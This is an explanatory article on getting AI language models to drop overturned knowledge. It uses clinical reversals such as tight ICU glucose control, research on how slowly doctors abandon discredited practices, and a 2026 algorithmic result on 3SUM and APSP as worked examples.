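# Getting AI systems to drop knowledge that has been overturned

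## What it means for knowledge to be overturned, and for a model to drop it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and some of the claims in that text have since turned out to be wrong. A model can go on repeating a medical recommendation years after a trial has discredited it. It can also give the right answer when asked directly but still rely on the wrong one when drafting a treatment plan. Engineers try to correct this in several ways. Researchers have measured how long clinicians take to give up treatments that trials have shown to be useless or harmful, which provides a human comparison.

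### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill people often develop high blood sugar, even if they have never had diabetes. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, reported a randomised trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,548 adults on ventilators in a surgical intensive care unit. One group received enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), roughly the range of a healthy person before breakfast. The comparison group received insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dL, with a target of 180 to 200. Tight control cut the share of patients who died in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%.

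Critical care organisations then pushed strongly for early adoption in medical as well as surgical units, according to NEJM Clinician, a *New England Journal of Medicine* site that summarises research for doctors. But every patient in the trial had come from a surgical unit, and the Leuven researchers later failed to repeat the finding in their own medical unit.

The larger test was the NICE-SUGAR trial, published as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009). Its investigators randomly assigned 6,104 patients to a blood sugar target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or to a target of 180 or less. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, against 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the result is very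 hard to reconcile with a benefit like Leuven's. Severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar at or below 40 mg/dL) occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group. The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) names hypoglycaemia as a possible contributor to the worse outcomes.

The two trials had different comparison groups. Leuven's comparison patients had blood sugar of 180 to 200 mg/dL, while NICE-SUGAR's had a target of 180 or less. NICE-SUGAR therefore discredited the very low target but did not support leaving high blood sugar untreated. A model that replaces "aim for 80 to 110" with "avoid insulin" is still wrong.

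### Reversal, replacement and discovery

Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) distinguish discovery, replacement and reversal in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, using examples from heart attack treatment. In a discovery, doctors adopt something new, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. In a replacement, a better treatment takes the place of one that worked, as when tenecteplase replaced alteplase, an earlier clot-dissolving drug. In a reversal, a practice in current use proves ineffective or harmful, as happened with encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which doctors once gave to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack.

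The same idea applies to claims of any kind. A reversal occurs when strong new evidence, or an authoritative decision such as a retraction, shows that an accepted claim or practice was wrong, useless or harmful. The old claim is the one that was overturned, and the current claim is the one that replaced it.

Anyone correcting a model needs to know which kind of change has happened. A discovery adds new knowledge without requiring the model to drop anything it learned earlier. When a better treatment replaces an older one, the model mostly needs to change how it ranks them, because the older one still works, as alteplase still dissolves clots. After a reversal, the model has to stop basing answers on the old recommendation altogether, even though the articles that taught it, perhaps many of them, are still in the training data. Niven and colleagues call the corresponding step for clinicians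 de-adoption, which means discontinuing a practice after adopting it.

Reversals are not rare. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. It found 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of a medical practice, and 396 of these, or 13%, were reversals, in which an established practice did no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The 13% understates how often tests of established practice end in reversal, because 1,373 of the trials tested something novel and had nothing to reverse. Among the remaining 1,644, the share is 24%. An earlier review of a single journal, cited by Niven and colleagues, found that 40% of tests of established practice were reversals.

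Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and editors choose what appears in three prestigious journals, so this result does not mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Some of the 396 are also better supported than others. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. The count excludes NICE-SUGAR because it appeared in the *New England Journal* two years too early. Many of the practices mainly failed to help. For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent clots in the leg, but a trial of about 2,500 patients later found clots in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not.

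### A reversal in computer science

Theoretical computer science had its own case in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether some three of n given whole numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody lowered either exponent, and researchers came to assume that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps or APSP in n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. In a note he drafted around 2024, Bill Gasarch called both conjectures "widely believed". He published the note, with some rueful comments, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

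Both were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The saving is tiny, since n^0.0008 is less than 1.02 even for a billion numbers. But theorists had been using the two hypotheses as premises. For many problems, they had proved that a fast algorithm would yield a fast algorithm for 3SUM or APSP, and had concluded that the problem was probably hard. One example is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. With integer costs of moderate size, it too now has an algorithm that takes n^2.9995 steps. The proofs connecting these problems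 remain valid, and they now extend the speed-up from one problem to another. A model corrected only on the sentence "3SUM needs quadratic time" would therefore retain many conclusions that rested on it, but discarding the whole subject would also remove the valid proofs.

### How a claim gets into a model

Models trained before October 2026 learned both hypotheses as standard assumptions, and the way they learned them explains why correction is awkward. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, the numbers inside the function, start out random. During training, a program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The penalty is the negative natural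 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of answers.

That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. If an article from 2004 recommends 80 to 110 mg/dL, predicting "110" at the right place lowers the penalty, and training shifts the weights toward that prediction regardless of what the NICE-SUGAR trial showed five years later. Reports of the trial in the training data shift the weights the other way. The finished model's answer depends partly on the balance between these effects.

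Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. A closed-book test measures it by asking the model questions without giving it documents or search. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, and from then on the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

The user's question and any pages that a search tool fetches enter the model as text and affect its probabilities for that exchange only. An editor can read what a document in the input says and replace it in a minute. The weights can't be edited this way, because billions of numbers jointly produce the answers on every subject. Every answer draws on both the input and the weights, and the two can conflict.

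### One wrong answer, three possible conditions

Suppose a doctor asks a model to draft insulin orders for a ventilated patient, and the draft aims for a blood glucose of 80 to 110 mg/dL. Perhaps the training data never contained the reversal of that target. This is implausible for any current model, because the NICE-SUGAR trial is so old and famous, but it is normal for a model with a mid-2026 cutoff when the subject is 3SUM.

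A model may also repeat the old claim even though its data contained the reversal, for instance because so many older articles and protocols repeat that claim. Such a model gives the low target even when asked plainly what the recommended range is.

A model can also state the current claim but fail to apply it. For example, it may correctly report the extra deaths and the safer blood sugar target when asked what NICE-SUGAR found, but still use the old target when asked to write insulin orders with no mention of the trial.

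The remedy depends on which condition the model is in, and the draft alone doesn't show that. Adding a report of the reversal helps if the data lacked one, but may do little if the data already contained such reports. A model that can state the current claim but doesn't apply it is the most likely to mislead anyone who has to certify a correction, because it will pass a test of direct questions.

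### What dropping a claim should mean

A usable standard therefore has to cover what a model does with a claim as well as what it states when asked. A model has dropped an old claim when it meets all of these conditions:

1. It stops asserting the old claim. Asked for a general glucose target in intensive care, it does not offer 80 to 110 mg/dL.
2. It stops reasoning from the old claim. Insulin orders do not assume the low target, and an answer about algorithms does not infer that a problem is hard merely because 3SUM reduces to it.
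3. It states the current claim with its conditions.
4. It can still report the old claim as history.

Stating the conditions takes care, as blood sugar targets for critically ill adults illustrate. *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (Honarmand, Sirimaturos and Hirshberg, 2024) advises starting treatment in adults when blood sugar persists at 180 mg/dL or above. It suggests against using insulin to target 80 to 139 and favours 140 to 200, with moderate certainty. The American Diabetes Association sets a narrower goal of 140 to 180 for most of these patients. It allows roughly 110 to 140 for selected patients, such as those having heart surgery, if staff can achieve it without significant hypoglycaemia. The starting threshold of 180 has held up in the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline for severe infection, and in the 2026 diabetes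 standards, according to an overview in NEJM Clinician.

Even the claim that tight control raises deaths needs qualifying. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, compared tight control, guided by a dosing algorithm, with giving insulin only above 215 mg/dL. The trial had 9,230 patients, and both groups went without intravenous feeding for a week. Deaths at 90 days were 10.5% with tight control and 10.1% without, a difference well within chance, and severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups. The harm in NICE-SUGAR thus seems to depend on how staff feed patients and how well they avoid hypoglycaemia, though the later trial found no survival benefit that would justify returning to the low target. It is also unsettled whether one range suits everybody. Honarmand and colleagues call for trials of targets matched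 to a patient's usual blood sugar, and *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* describes the choice between universal and personal targets as still controversial. A model that gives a single number with full confidence is therefore stating only part of the current claim.

The requirement about history means that a fix can't simply erase all trace of the old claim. It is still true that the Leuven trial found fewer deaths. Somebody reviewing hospital records from 2005 needs to know what professional bodies recommended then, and a student reading an older paper needs to know what "3SUM-hard" was supposed to imply. If a model denies that anyone ever recommended tight control, the correction has removed accurate knowledge.

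Developers and users have four main ways to get a model to drop overturned knowledge. Retrieval override places current documents in the model's input, without changing its weights, so that the documents prevail over what the weights would otherwise produce. Knowledge editing makes a small change to the weights, meant to alter one fact and leave the rest intact. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Corrective retraining continues the model's training on documents or questions that state the current claim.

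## How quickly clinicians abandon reversed practices, and what speeds them up

Hospital records and insurance claims show that doctors abandon practices at different speeds after a trial discredits them. Surgeons began to give up one breast cancer operation as soon as a trial's results came out at a conference. American intensive care units kept about as many patients as before at the old low blood sugar levels for almost four years after the NICE-SUGAR trial found more deaths with tight control.

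### Tight control after NICE-SUGAR

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 patients who entered 113 American intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. It classified each patient by their most extreme blood sugar reading from the first day. Readings of 80 to 110 mg/dL counted as tight control, below 70 as hypoglycaemia, and 180 or more as hyperglycaemia. Before the Leuven trial appeared, 17.2% of patients had tight control, 3.0% had hypoglycaemia and 40.2% had hyperglycaemia.

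The study is an interrupted time series, a design for judging the effect of an event that reaches everybody at once. The analyst fits a straight line to the measurements up to the event, then lets the line jump and change its slope from that date on. In its simplest form the equation is

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t)

where Y is the share of patients with tight control at time t, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the trend that already existed, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. A plain before-and-after comparison would confuse the old trend with the effect of the event. Here there were two events, the publication of Leuven and the publication of NICE-SUGAR.

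After Leuven, the share of patients with tight control rose by a relative 1.7% per quarter (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 2.3%), meaning 1.7% of the existing share, which is far less than 1.7 percentage points. At that pace the share would have grown from 17% to between 26% and 28% by the time NICE-SUGAR appeared, so most patients did not have tight control even when enthusiasm for it was highest. Over the same period, hypoglycaemia rose by a relative 2.5% per quarter and hyperglycaemia fell by a relative 0.6%.

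After NICE-SUGAR, the shares of patients with tight blood sugar control and with hyperglycaemia did not change. Hypoglycaemia immediately fell by 22.4% in relative terms (13.2% to 30.1%), then stayed level. Staff seem to have responded to the most obvious danger, very low readings, while keeping the target range that caused them.

Units may have raised their targets a little without changing the share of patients in the tight range, but this could not have hidden much of a change. Patients moving up from below 70 could have replaced others moving out of the top of the range, but few patients had readings that low. At the reported growth rate, they made up 5% or 6% of patients by 2009, so a 22% fall affected little more than one patient in a hundred, compared with about ten in a hundred for the earlier rise in tight control.

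The measure is the weaker point, because a blood sugar reading doesn't show what the doctor intended. Many patients have a reading of 95 without any insulin, as the 17.2% before Leuven shows. 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of a comparison series, without which the trial's effect can't be separated from that of any other change in 2009. Using the most extreme reading adds to the difficulty. A patient who arrives at 250 and reaches 100 by evening counts as hyperglycaemic, however determined the staff were to lower the level.

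An average of the first day's readings would have been a better guide. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, cite a check on more than 8,000 patients in which the first-day average differed from the whole-stay average by only about 3 mg/dL. They studied 176,505 patients in 49 units over the two years before and the two years after NICE-SUGAR, using the midpoint of each patient's highest and lowest first-day readings. A unit counted as practising tight control if its median was below 116 mg/dL. No unit met that threshold before or after the trial, and the overall average rose only from 143 to 145 mg/dL.

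That line is flat for a different reason than the American one. Australian and New Zealand units already gave patients much the same treatment as NICE-SUGAR's comparison group received, so they had nothing to abandon. Measuring de-adoption therefore requires first checking that clinicians had adopted the practice.

Units' own reports don't reliably show how tightly they control patients' glucose. In an earlier study from the same two countries, 41% of units reported tight control for at least some patients, yet first-day readings from about that time averaged 157 mg/dL. In Germany, according to research that Kaukonen and colleagues cite, 65% of units believed they kept patients with sepsis under tight control, but only 6% of patients were in the target range.

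Some intensive care units did change their practice. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) tracked seven Dutch units from September 2008 to July 2014. Average blood sugar rose, and readings in the normal and low ranges became less common. Practice shifted after NICE-SUGAR and the 2012 Surviving Sepsis guideline, but it shifted more often after units rewrote their local guidelines. Nurses adjust insulin hour by hour from a written protocol, so a trial may have little effect on care until someone changes the protocol.

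Other American data fit a slow and uneven response. *Trends in glycemic control over a 2‐year period in 126 US hospitals* (2013) compared bedside glucose readings from 2007 and 2009. The average in intensive care went from 166 to 167 mg/dL. In the 11 academic hospitals, which had started with the lowest average and so had the most room to loosen control, it rose from 150 to 156. Across all the hospitals, the share of days with a reading below 40 mg/dL fell from 1.4% to 1.1%. The 2009 figures include the weeks before NICE-SUGAR was published and end too early to show a gradual change. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2015) found a larger shift at one London hospital, where the average among patients with septic shock rose from 103 to 137 mg/dL between 2005 and 2013.

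The American College of Physicians summarised the main American study and a commentary on it in *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015). The commentary advised hospitals to phase in new practices gradually and, where possible, to wait until several good trials had confirmed them. The experience with tight glycemic control strongly supports this advice.

### Practices that doctors dropped quickly

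Surgeons treating early breast cancer used to remove many of the lymph nodes in the armpit, an operation called axillary lymph node dissection. A trial from 1999 to 2004 found that patients who met certain criteria could do without it. The investigators presented the results at a conference in 2010 and published them in 2011. Using cancer registry data, *Contrary To Conventional Wisdom, Physicians Abandoned A Breast Cancer Treatment* (2016) estimated that the share of patients having the operation fell by 32.6 percentage points after publication. The decline had begun immediately after the presentation.

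Differences in what stopping each practice involves are a plausible explanation for the gap in speed, though a comparison of two cases can't establish it. A surgeon decides about dissection once for each patient, and leaving it out makes the operation shorter. Blood sugar control continues day and night and involves many staff following standing orders. The breast cancer trial also identified which patients could safely skip dissection, whereas NICE-SUGAR supported changing from one blood sugar target to another.

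Use of hormone therapy for menopause also declined fast after 2002, when the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, reported harm from a treatment that many women took for years. Regulators have since revised the warnings, but the episode still shows how prescribing responded to the evidence of the time. The review of de-adoption research by Niven and colleagues includes seven studies of hormone use, all of which found a decline. One described the response as rapid, and another found a larger fall than after an earlier trial, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study.

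Doctors may not have caused the decline. One of the seven studies could not tell whether patients or physicians had started it, and a woman who reads about a trial in a newspaper can stop taking her tablets. Another found that manufacturers cut their spending on promotion substantially after the trial, which reduced the pressure to keep using the treatment. Neither explanation applies to tight glucose control, because a patient on a ventilator can't refuse an insulin protocol and there was no advertising campaign to cut.

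Partial declines are common too. After the COURAGE trial found no adequate benefit from opening narrowed heart arteries with balloons and stents in stable coronary disease, three studies found that use of the procedure fell. In one of them, a considerable number of patients with stable angina still received it. The OAT trial, which tested the same kind of procedure, had no visible effect on practice, even after guideline writers adopted its findings.

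The review found 26 studies in which nobody had run a campaign or imposed a ban, and 23 of them recorded a fall in use. That proportion makes doctors look more responsive than they are, because even a slow or partial fall counts, and researchers have more reason to write up a practice that changed than one that didn't. The studies also overlap in subject, with six of the 26 concerning hormone therapy.

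### Who gives up a practice

Doctors vary widely around the average. In *De-adoption and exnovation in the use of carotid revascularization*, Bekelis, Skinner and colleagues (2017) studied a procedure that reopens a narrowed neck artery, by surgery or with a stent, to prevent strokes. They followed 9,158 American physicians who performed it in 2006 and 2007 on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. By 2012 and 2013, the group was doing 37.7% fewer procedures.

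Two thirds of that fall came from physicians who continued but did fewer procedures, which Bekelis and colleagues call exnovation. About 45% of the physicians stopped, but they accounted for only a third of the decline, so most of them can't have done many procedures before. Counting the doctors who quit therefore wouldn't show how many operations were avoided.

Cardiologists cut back by 77.5% and interventional radiologists by 73.0%, while vascular surgeons cut back by only 32.3% and thoracic surgeons by 37.7%. The procedure made up a larger share of the surgeons' work. Across specialties, a larger share was correlated with a smaller decline (0.986), but the calculation included only six specialties. Income is an obvious explanation, but surgeons who have built a career around a procedure may also believe in it more. Bekelis and colleagues concluded that the pattern could not be explained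 by some specialists handing their patients to others.

Physicians with at least 25 years of experience cut back more than those with fewer than 12. The size of the gap is uncertain. The abstract gives an extra 23.0%, while the main regression gives 15.9%, with an interval from 1.5% to 33.3%. Bekelis and colleagues suggest that the more experienced physicians may have seen more bad outcomes over their careers. They also speculate that doctors who adopt a new procedure early may also abandon it early when the evidence turns against it.

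This was probably more a replacement than a reversal, because Bekelis and colleagues consider better drug treatment the most likely explanation for the decline. Guidelines had raised particular doubts about operating on people over 80, but physicians with many such patients cut back less than others. The study also could not distinguish surgeons' own decisions from a drop in referrals. The cohort is therefore good evidence about which physicians give up a declining procedure, but weaker evidence about which ones change their practice in response to a trial.

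The findings on frequent prescribers were different for drugs that treat anaemia in kidney disease. In October 2009 the TREAT trial found that darbepoetin, given to reach a high haemoglobin level, did not reduce deaths and raised the risk of stroke. In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its warning for the whole class. Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, found that kidney specialists, who used these drugs most, were largely more responsive than primary care doctors, although the difference was not consistent across insurance groups. Doctors who often use a treatment may come to depend on it, but they also have more reason to follow the trials about it.

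The timing in that study also shows how hard it is to attribute a decline to one trial. Among commercially insured patients, use of epoetin, the other main drug in the class, had fallen from 16% in January 2007 to 10% just before TREAT, after earlier studies had raised concerns. That decline sped up after TREAT, even though the trial tested darbepoetin. Darbepoetin's decline did not speed up after the trial, but its use dropped in all three insurance groups after the FDA revision, by 1.33 percentage points among the commercially insured.

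### Old claims in the journals

The literature that doctors consult to check a practice also changes slowly. In *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (2007), Tatsioni and colleagues sampled articles that cited two famous 1993 studies linking vitamin E with less heart disease. Those studies were observational, and large randomised trials, above all HOPE, later contradicted them. The team rated each article as favourable, equivocal or unfavourable to vitamin E. In 2005, half of the citing articles were still favourable.

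Articles from 2005 that also cited HOPE had about one seventeenth the odds of being favourable compared with articles from 1997, before the refutation (odds ratio 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). This does not prove that reading the trial changed anyone's mind, since authors who already doubted vitamin E had more reason to cite it. Authors who cited the trial also didn't always accept its result. In a separate sample of articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, only 41.4% were unfavourable.

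The pattern held for two other overturned claims. A much-cited 1981 article had proposed that beta-carotene protects against cancer, and trials contradicted it between 1994 and 1996. In 2006, 62.5% of the articles citing it were still favourable, as were 61.7% of those citing a 1996 article on oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, whose claim trials had contradicted only two years earlier. Nearly all these citations appeared in specialty journals.

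Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen disputed the refuting trials, pointing to possible biases or to differences in the people studied, the treatment and the outcomes. The favourable articles on beta-carotene did not consider the contrary evidence. Sending the refuting trial to someone who still favours beta-carotene might help, but authors who had already defended vitamin E would need a reply to their objections.

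### Why it is hard to stop

Lack of awareness can explain some of this, but it is a poor explanation for American intensive care, where the immediate fall in hypoglycaemia suggests that many units heard about NICE-SUGAR and acted on part of it.

For *The physician's experience of changing clinical practice*, Gupta, Boland and Aron (2017) interviewed 15 primary care physicians at a veterans' hospital in Cleveland and its clinics about practices they had tried to give up, including hormone replacement and prostate cancer screening. They call this process unlearning, which here means letting go of an outdated habit or belief, not retraining a neural network. The sample is small and comes from one institution, and people's accounts of their own motives can be wrong, but the interviews reveal obstacles that don't show up in billing records.

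Some of the reluctance was careful judgement. One doctor would not adopt a new guideline until she had read the data herself, because competing guidelines disagreed. The same caution would have helped patients in 2001, when a single trial led doctors to adopt tight control. Often only the next trial shows whether a doctor who distrusted a new result was being stubborn or was right.

Other obstacles came from patients and colleagues. Some patients resisted when a doctor advised them to stop taking ibuprofen. New cholesterol guidelines had dropped routine liver tests for patients on statins, and one physician had accepted the change, but a nurse in her clinic kept ordering the tests before appointments. An institution can keep applying an old claim after the people in it have stopped believing it, which fits the Dutch finding that blood sugar control changed more often after units rewrote their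 local guidelines.

Professional pride is part of why clinicians are slow to abandon reversed practices. One physician described her discomfort at finding that a subject she thought she had mastered had changed. Several physicians found it easier to add a practice than to remove one, and a doctor three years out of training said, "Telling people to stop doing something is almost close to impossible." Stopping an old drug, unlike starting a new one, can feel like withholding care, and it implies that earlier patients received the drug for nothing.

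People who accept a correction may still reason from the original information, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment, volunteers read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a storage cupboard held paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the cupboard was empty. Many can recall the correction when asked about it, but still mention the paint and gas when asked why there was so much smoke. The old detail has less influence if the correction also gives another cause, such as arson.

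These experiments use stories that people encountered only minutes earlier, so applying the results to a doctor's working habits is an extrapolation. But they show that people, like models, can remember a correction without using it. Old habits may also return. A behaviour usually fades when it stops bringing a reward, but Gupta and colleagues note that some researchers think the original learning remains.

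None of this research measures how much each obstacle contributes to the delay. Protocols and shared routines seem to matter most for tight blood sugar control, which no individual doctor depended on for income. For neck artery procedures, income and belief in the operation are more likely causes, but the study could not separate their effects.

### What speeds up de-adoption

The best evidence on deliberate efforts comes from trials that tried to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that offer patients little or no benefit. In *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025) found 140 randomised trials and could pool results from 69. Many tested audit and feedback, in which someone measures what each doctor has been doing and reports it back, often alongside colleagues' results. Decision support means prompts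 or tools that guide doctors as they make a choice.

| Strategy, compared with no intervention | Trials | Change in low-value care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with decision support | 4 | −16% (−55% to +37%) | Very low |
| Educating patients | 4 | −16% (−51% to +21%) | Low |
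| Educating clinicians, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
| Educating clinicians and patients, with decision support | 3 | −31% (−56% to +3%) | Low |
| Educating clinicians and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

These are relative reductions, and the 23% for education with audit and feedback corresponds to about 7 percentage points. Moderate certainty means the true average effect is probably close to the estimate, and low certainty means it could be substantially different. The interval for education alone, which Raudasoja and colleagues describe as the most common strategy for improving healthcare, includes no effect.

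Feedback shows doctors a record of their own behaviour, which a lecture can't do. This matters if doctors misjudge what they do, as the German units did when they overestimated their control of blood sugar. Among trials that combined education with feedback, the more intensive programmes also reduced low-value care more, with an odds ratio of 0.59 compared with 0.82 in the others (1 would mean no effect).

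A hospital copying one of these programmes can't count on getting the average result. For education with feedback, the odds ratio expected in a new setting ranges from 0.41, a large improvement, to 1.30, a deterioration. Trials that randomised whole practices or groups found a clear benefit, while those that randomised individuals found none, although Raudasoja and colleagues rate the credibility of that difference as low. The trials of patient education alone followed people for a median of only 24 days.

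It is also unclear how much combining methods helps. Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023), in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, analysed 121 randomised trials from hospitals, long-term care and primary care. The median reduction in low-value care, beyond any change under usual care, was 17%. The median was 15% for strategies with one component and 20% for those with several, a small gap given how widely results varied. But in trials that compared two strategies directly, the one with more components generally did better. These trials are a fairer test because both groups face the same problem in the same setting. Adding a component is probably worthwhile, though the 34% at the bottom of the table may overstate the benefit of the fullest combination.

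Few of these trials involved a reversal. In the primary care review, 54% aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing. Antibiotics remain the right treatment for many infections, so doctors in those trials needed only to prescribe them more selectively. Of the 121 trials in the broader review, 113 tried to reduce a practice and only seven tried to end one. Researchers also rarely checked whether the effect lasted. Nine trials in that review compared a strategy with usual care again some months later, and the benefit had persisted in four.

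One hormone therapy study in the review by Niven and colleagues deals more directly with a reversed practice. It found that women stopped treatment at a higher rate after a tailored programme for both patients and clinicians than after the media reported the Women's Health Initiative results. The study tracked use over time without randomising anyone, so some of the later fall in use may have been a delayed response to the news.

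Taking a product off the market leaves doctors much less choice. All 13 studies of active measures in that review found a decline, and nine of them concerned withdrawn drugs. But seven of those nine covered the withdrawal of the painkiller rofecoxib, so there are fewer independent cases than the number of studies suggests. The diet drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine are more informative because reports of harm had not changed prescribing, which fell only once the drugs were withdrawn. The London hospital stopped using activated protein C for septic shock when a negative trial coincided with the drug's withdrawal.

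Withdrawing a treatment also affects the use of related ones. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, doctors treated its danger as a property of the whole class and prescribed less of the related drugs still on sale, while prescriptions for older anti-inflammatory drugs rose. Their caution was justified only if the related drugs shared the risk. Someone correcting an AI model similarly has to judge whether claims related to the overturned one are also wrong.

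Warnings that leave a drug on sale have had mixed results. The FDA's most prominent type of warning made no difference to the use of cisapride, a stomach drug, but use of anaemia drugs dropped immediately after their warning was revised. In England, reminders of official "do not do" recommendations had no detectable effect on caesarean sections for women with hepatitis or on fertility procedures.

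Changes in payment ought to help where a practice persists because it brings in income, but randomised trials offer almost no evidence on this. The main analysis by Heus and colleagues included only two trials with a financial component, with a median reduction of 7%, and both combined that component with other measures. Governments and insurers usually change payment rules for everybody at once, so researchers have to rely on before-and-after data. Vu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less use of anaemia drugs after American payment rules changed. New trials and safety warnings appeared in the same period, so it is difficult to say how much of the fall the payment changes caused.

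## Establishing that a claim has been overturned and stating what replaces it

Before correcting a model, people have to confirm that the old claim is wrong and write down what replaces it. Every correction method can install a false claim as easily as a true one, so a mistake at this stage ends up in the model.

### Signals of a reversal

A large randomised trial is usually the strongest single piece of evidence against a medical practice. It is most convincing when it tests the practice as doctors use it and measures an outcome that matters to patients, such as deaths in NICE-SUGAR. But a trial compares only the options its investigators chose, so it can discredit a recommendation without showing which replacement is best.

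A systematic review gathers all the trials on a question, which protects against a single misleading result. Reviews confirmed only about half of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted. Reviewers can also bias the result by choosing which trials to include. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes reviews of stents for stable angina that had industry sponsors or included cardiologists who perform the procedure among their authors. These reviews pooled stable patients with a different group who did benefit, and so attributed the benefit to both groups.

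A new guideline version states the current claim in a form a corrector can use directly. Its authority depends on the evidence behind it, and an analysis that Prasad and Ioannidis cite found only expert opinion behind 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations. A later guideline also doesn't necessarily supersede an earlier one. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a benchmark of guideline changes. Two documents were accepted as successive versions only if there was positive evidence that the later one updated or replaced the earlier. A newer date, a similar title or a shared publisher was not enough.

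A retraction doesn't by itself show that a claim is false, because journals also retract papers for reasons unrelated to whether their conclusions are true. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons given in the notices for about 12,650 retracted papers. Errors or unreliable results appeared in only 27% of the notices, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised finding may still be correct. After a retraction, the corrector therefore has to check what other evidence supports the claim. If there is none, the claim is unsupported, but nobody has shown it to be false.

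An official decision settles some claims. The French text of one EU directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and a published correction changed this to two years. The correction is the law, so there is nothing further to investigate. Similarly, a drug's label carries a warning if the regulator requires one. Whether the drug causes the harm is a separate question. The regulator's view on that is expert opinion and can be wrong.

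### Contradicted and unproven practices

Prasad and Ioannidis call a practice contradicted when the best evidence shows that it doesn't work or that its harms outweigh its benefits. They call it unproven when researchers have barely tested it or the evidence is too limited to show whether it works. Unproven practices are more common. An evaluation of the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews, found that the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions.

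A practice needs correction in the sense used here only if evidence has contradicted it, because only then is there a current claim to replace the old one. Writing "this does not work" about an untested practice teaches the model a claim that nobody has established. A model that presents an untested practice as proven does need fixing, but its error is overconfidence rather than outdated knowledge, so the fix is to have it state that good evidence is lacking.

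An unproven practice can later be shown to be worse than the alternative. In 2005 the FDA allowed limited use of a stent for narrowed arteries inside the skull, based on one uncontrolled study. In 2011 the only randomised trial of the device, SAMMPRIS, found that 14.7% of patients who received it had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on the best drug treatment. Calling the stent unproven was accurate until then, but a model that still does so is out of date.

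Defenders of a contradicted practice often produce new evidence for it. Prasad and Ioannidis call this "practice resuscitation". After COURAGE found that stents were no better than drugs as a first treatment for stable angina, a later trial, FAME 2, reported that stents guided by a pressure measurement reduced repeat procedures. Rates of heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease did not differ. Doctors had to place 10 stents to avoid one later procedure, close to the 12 in COURAGE.

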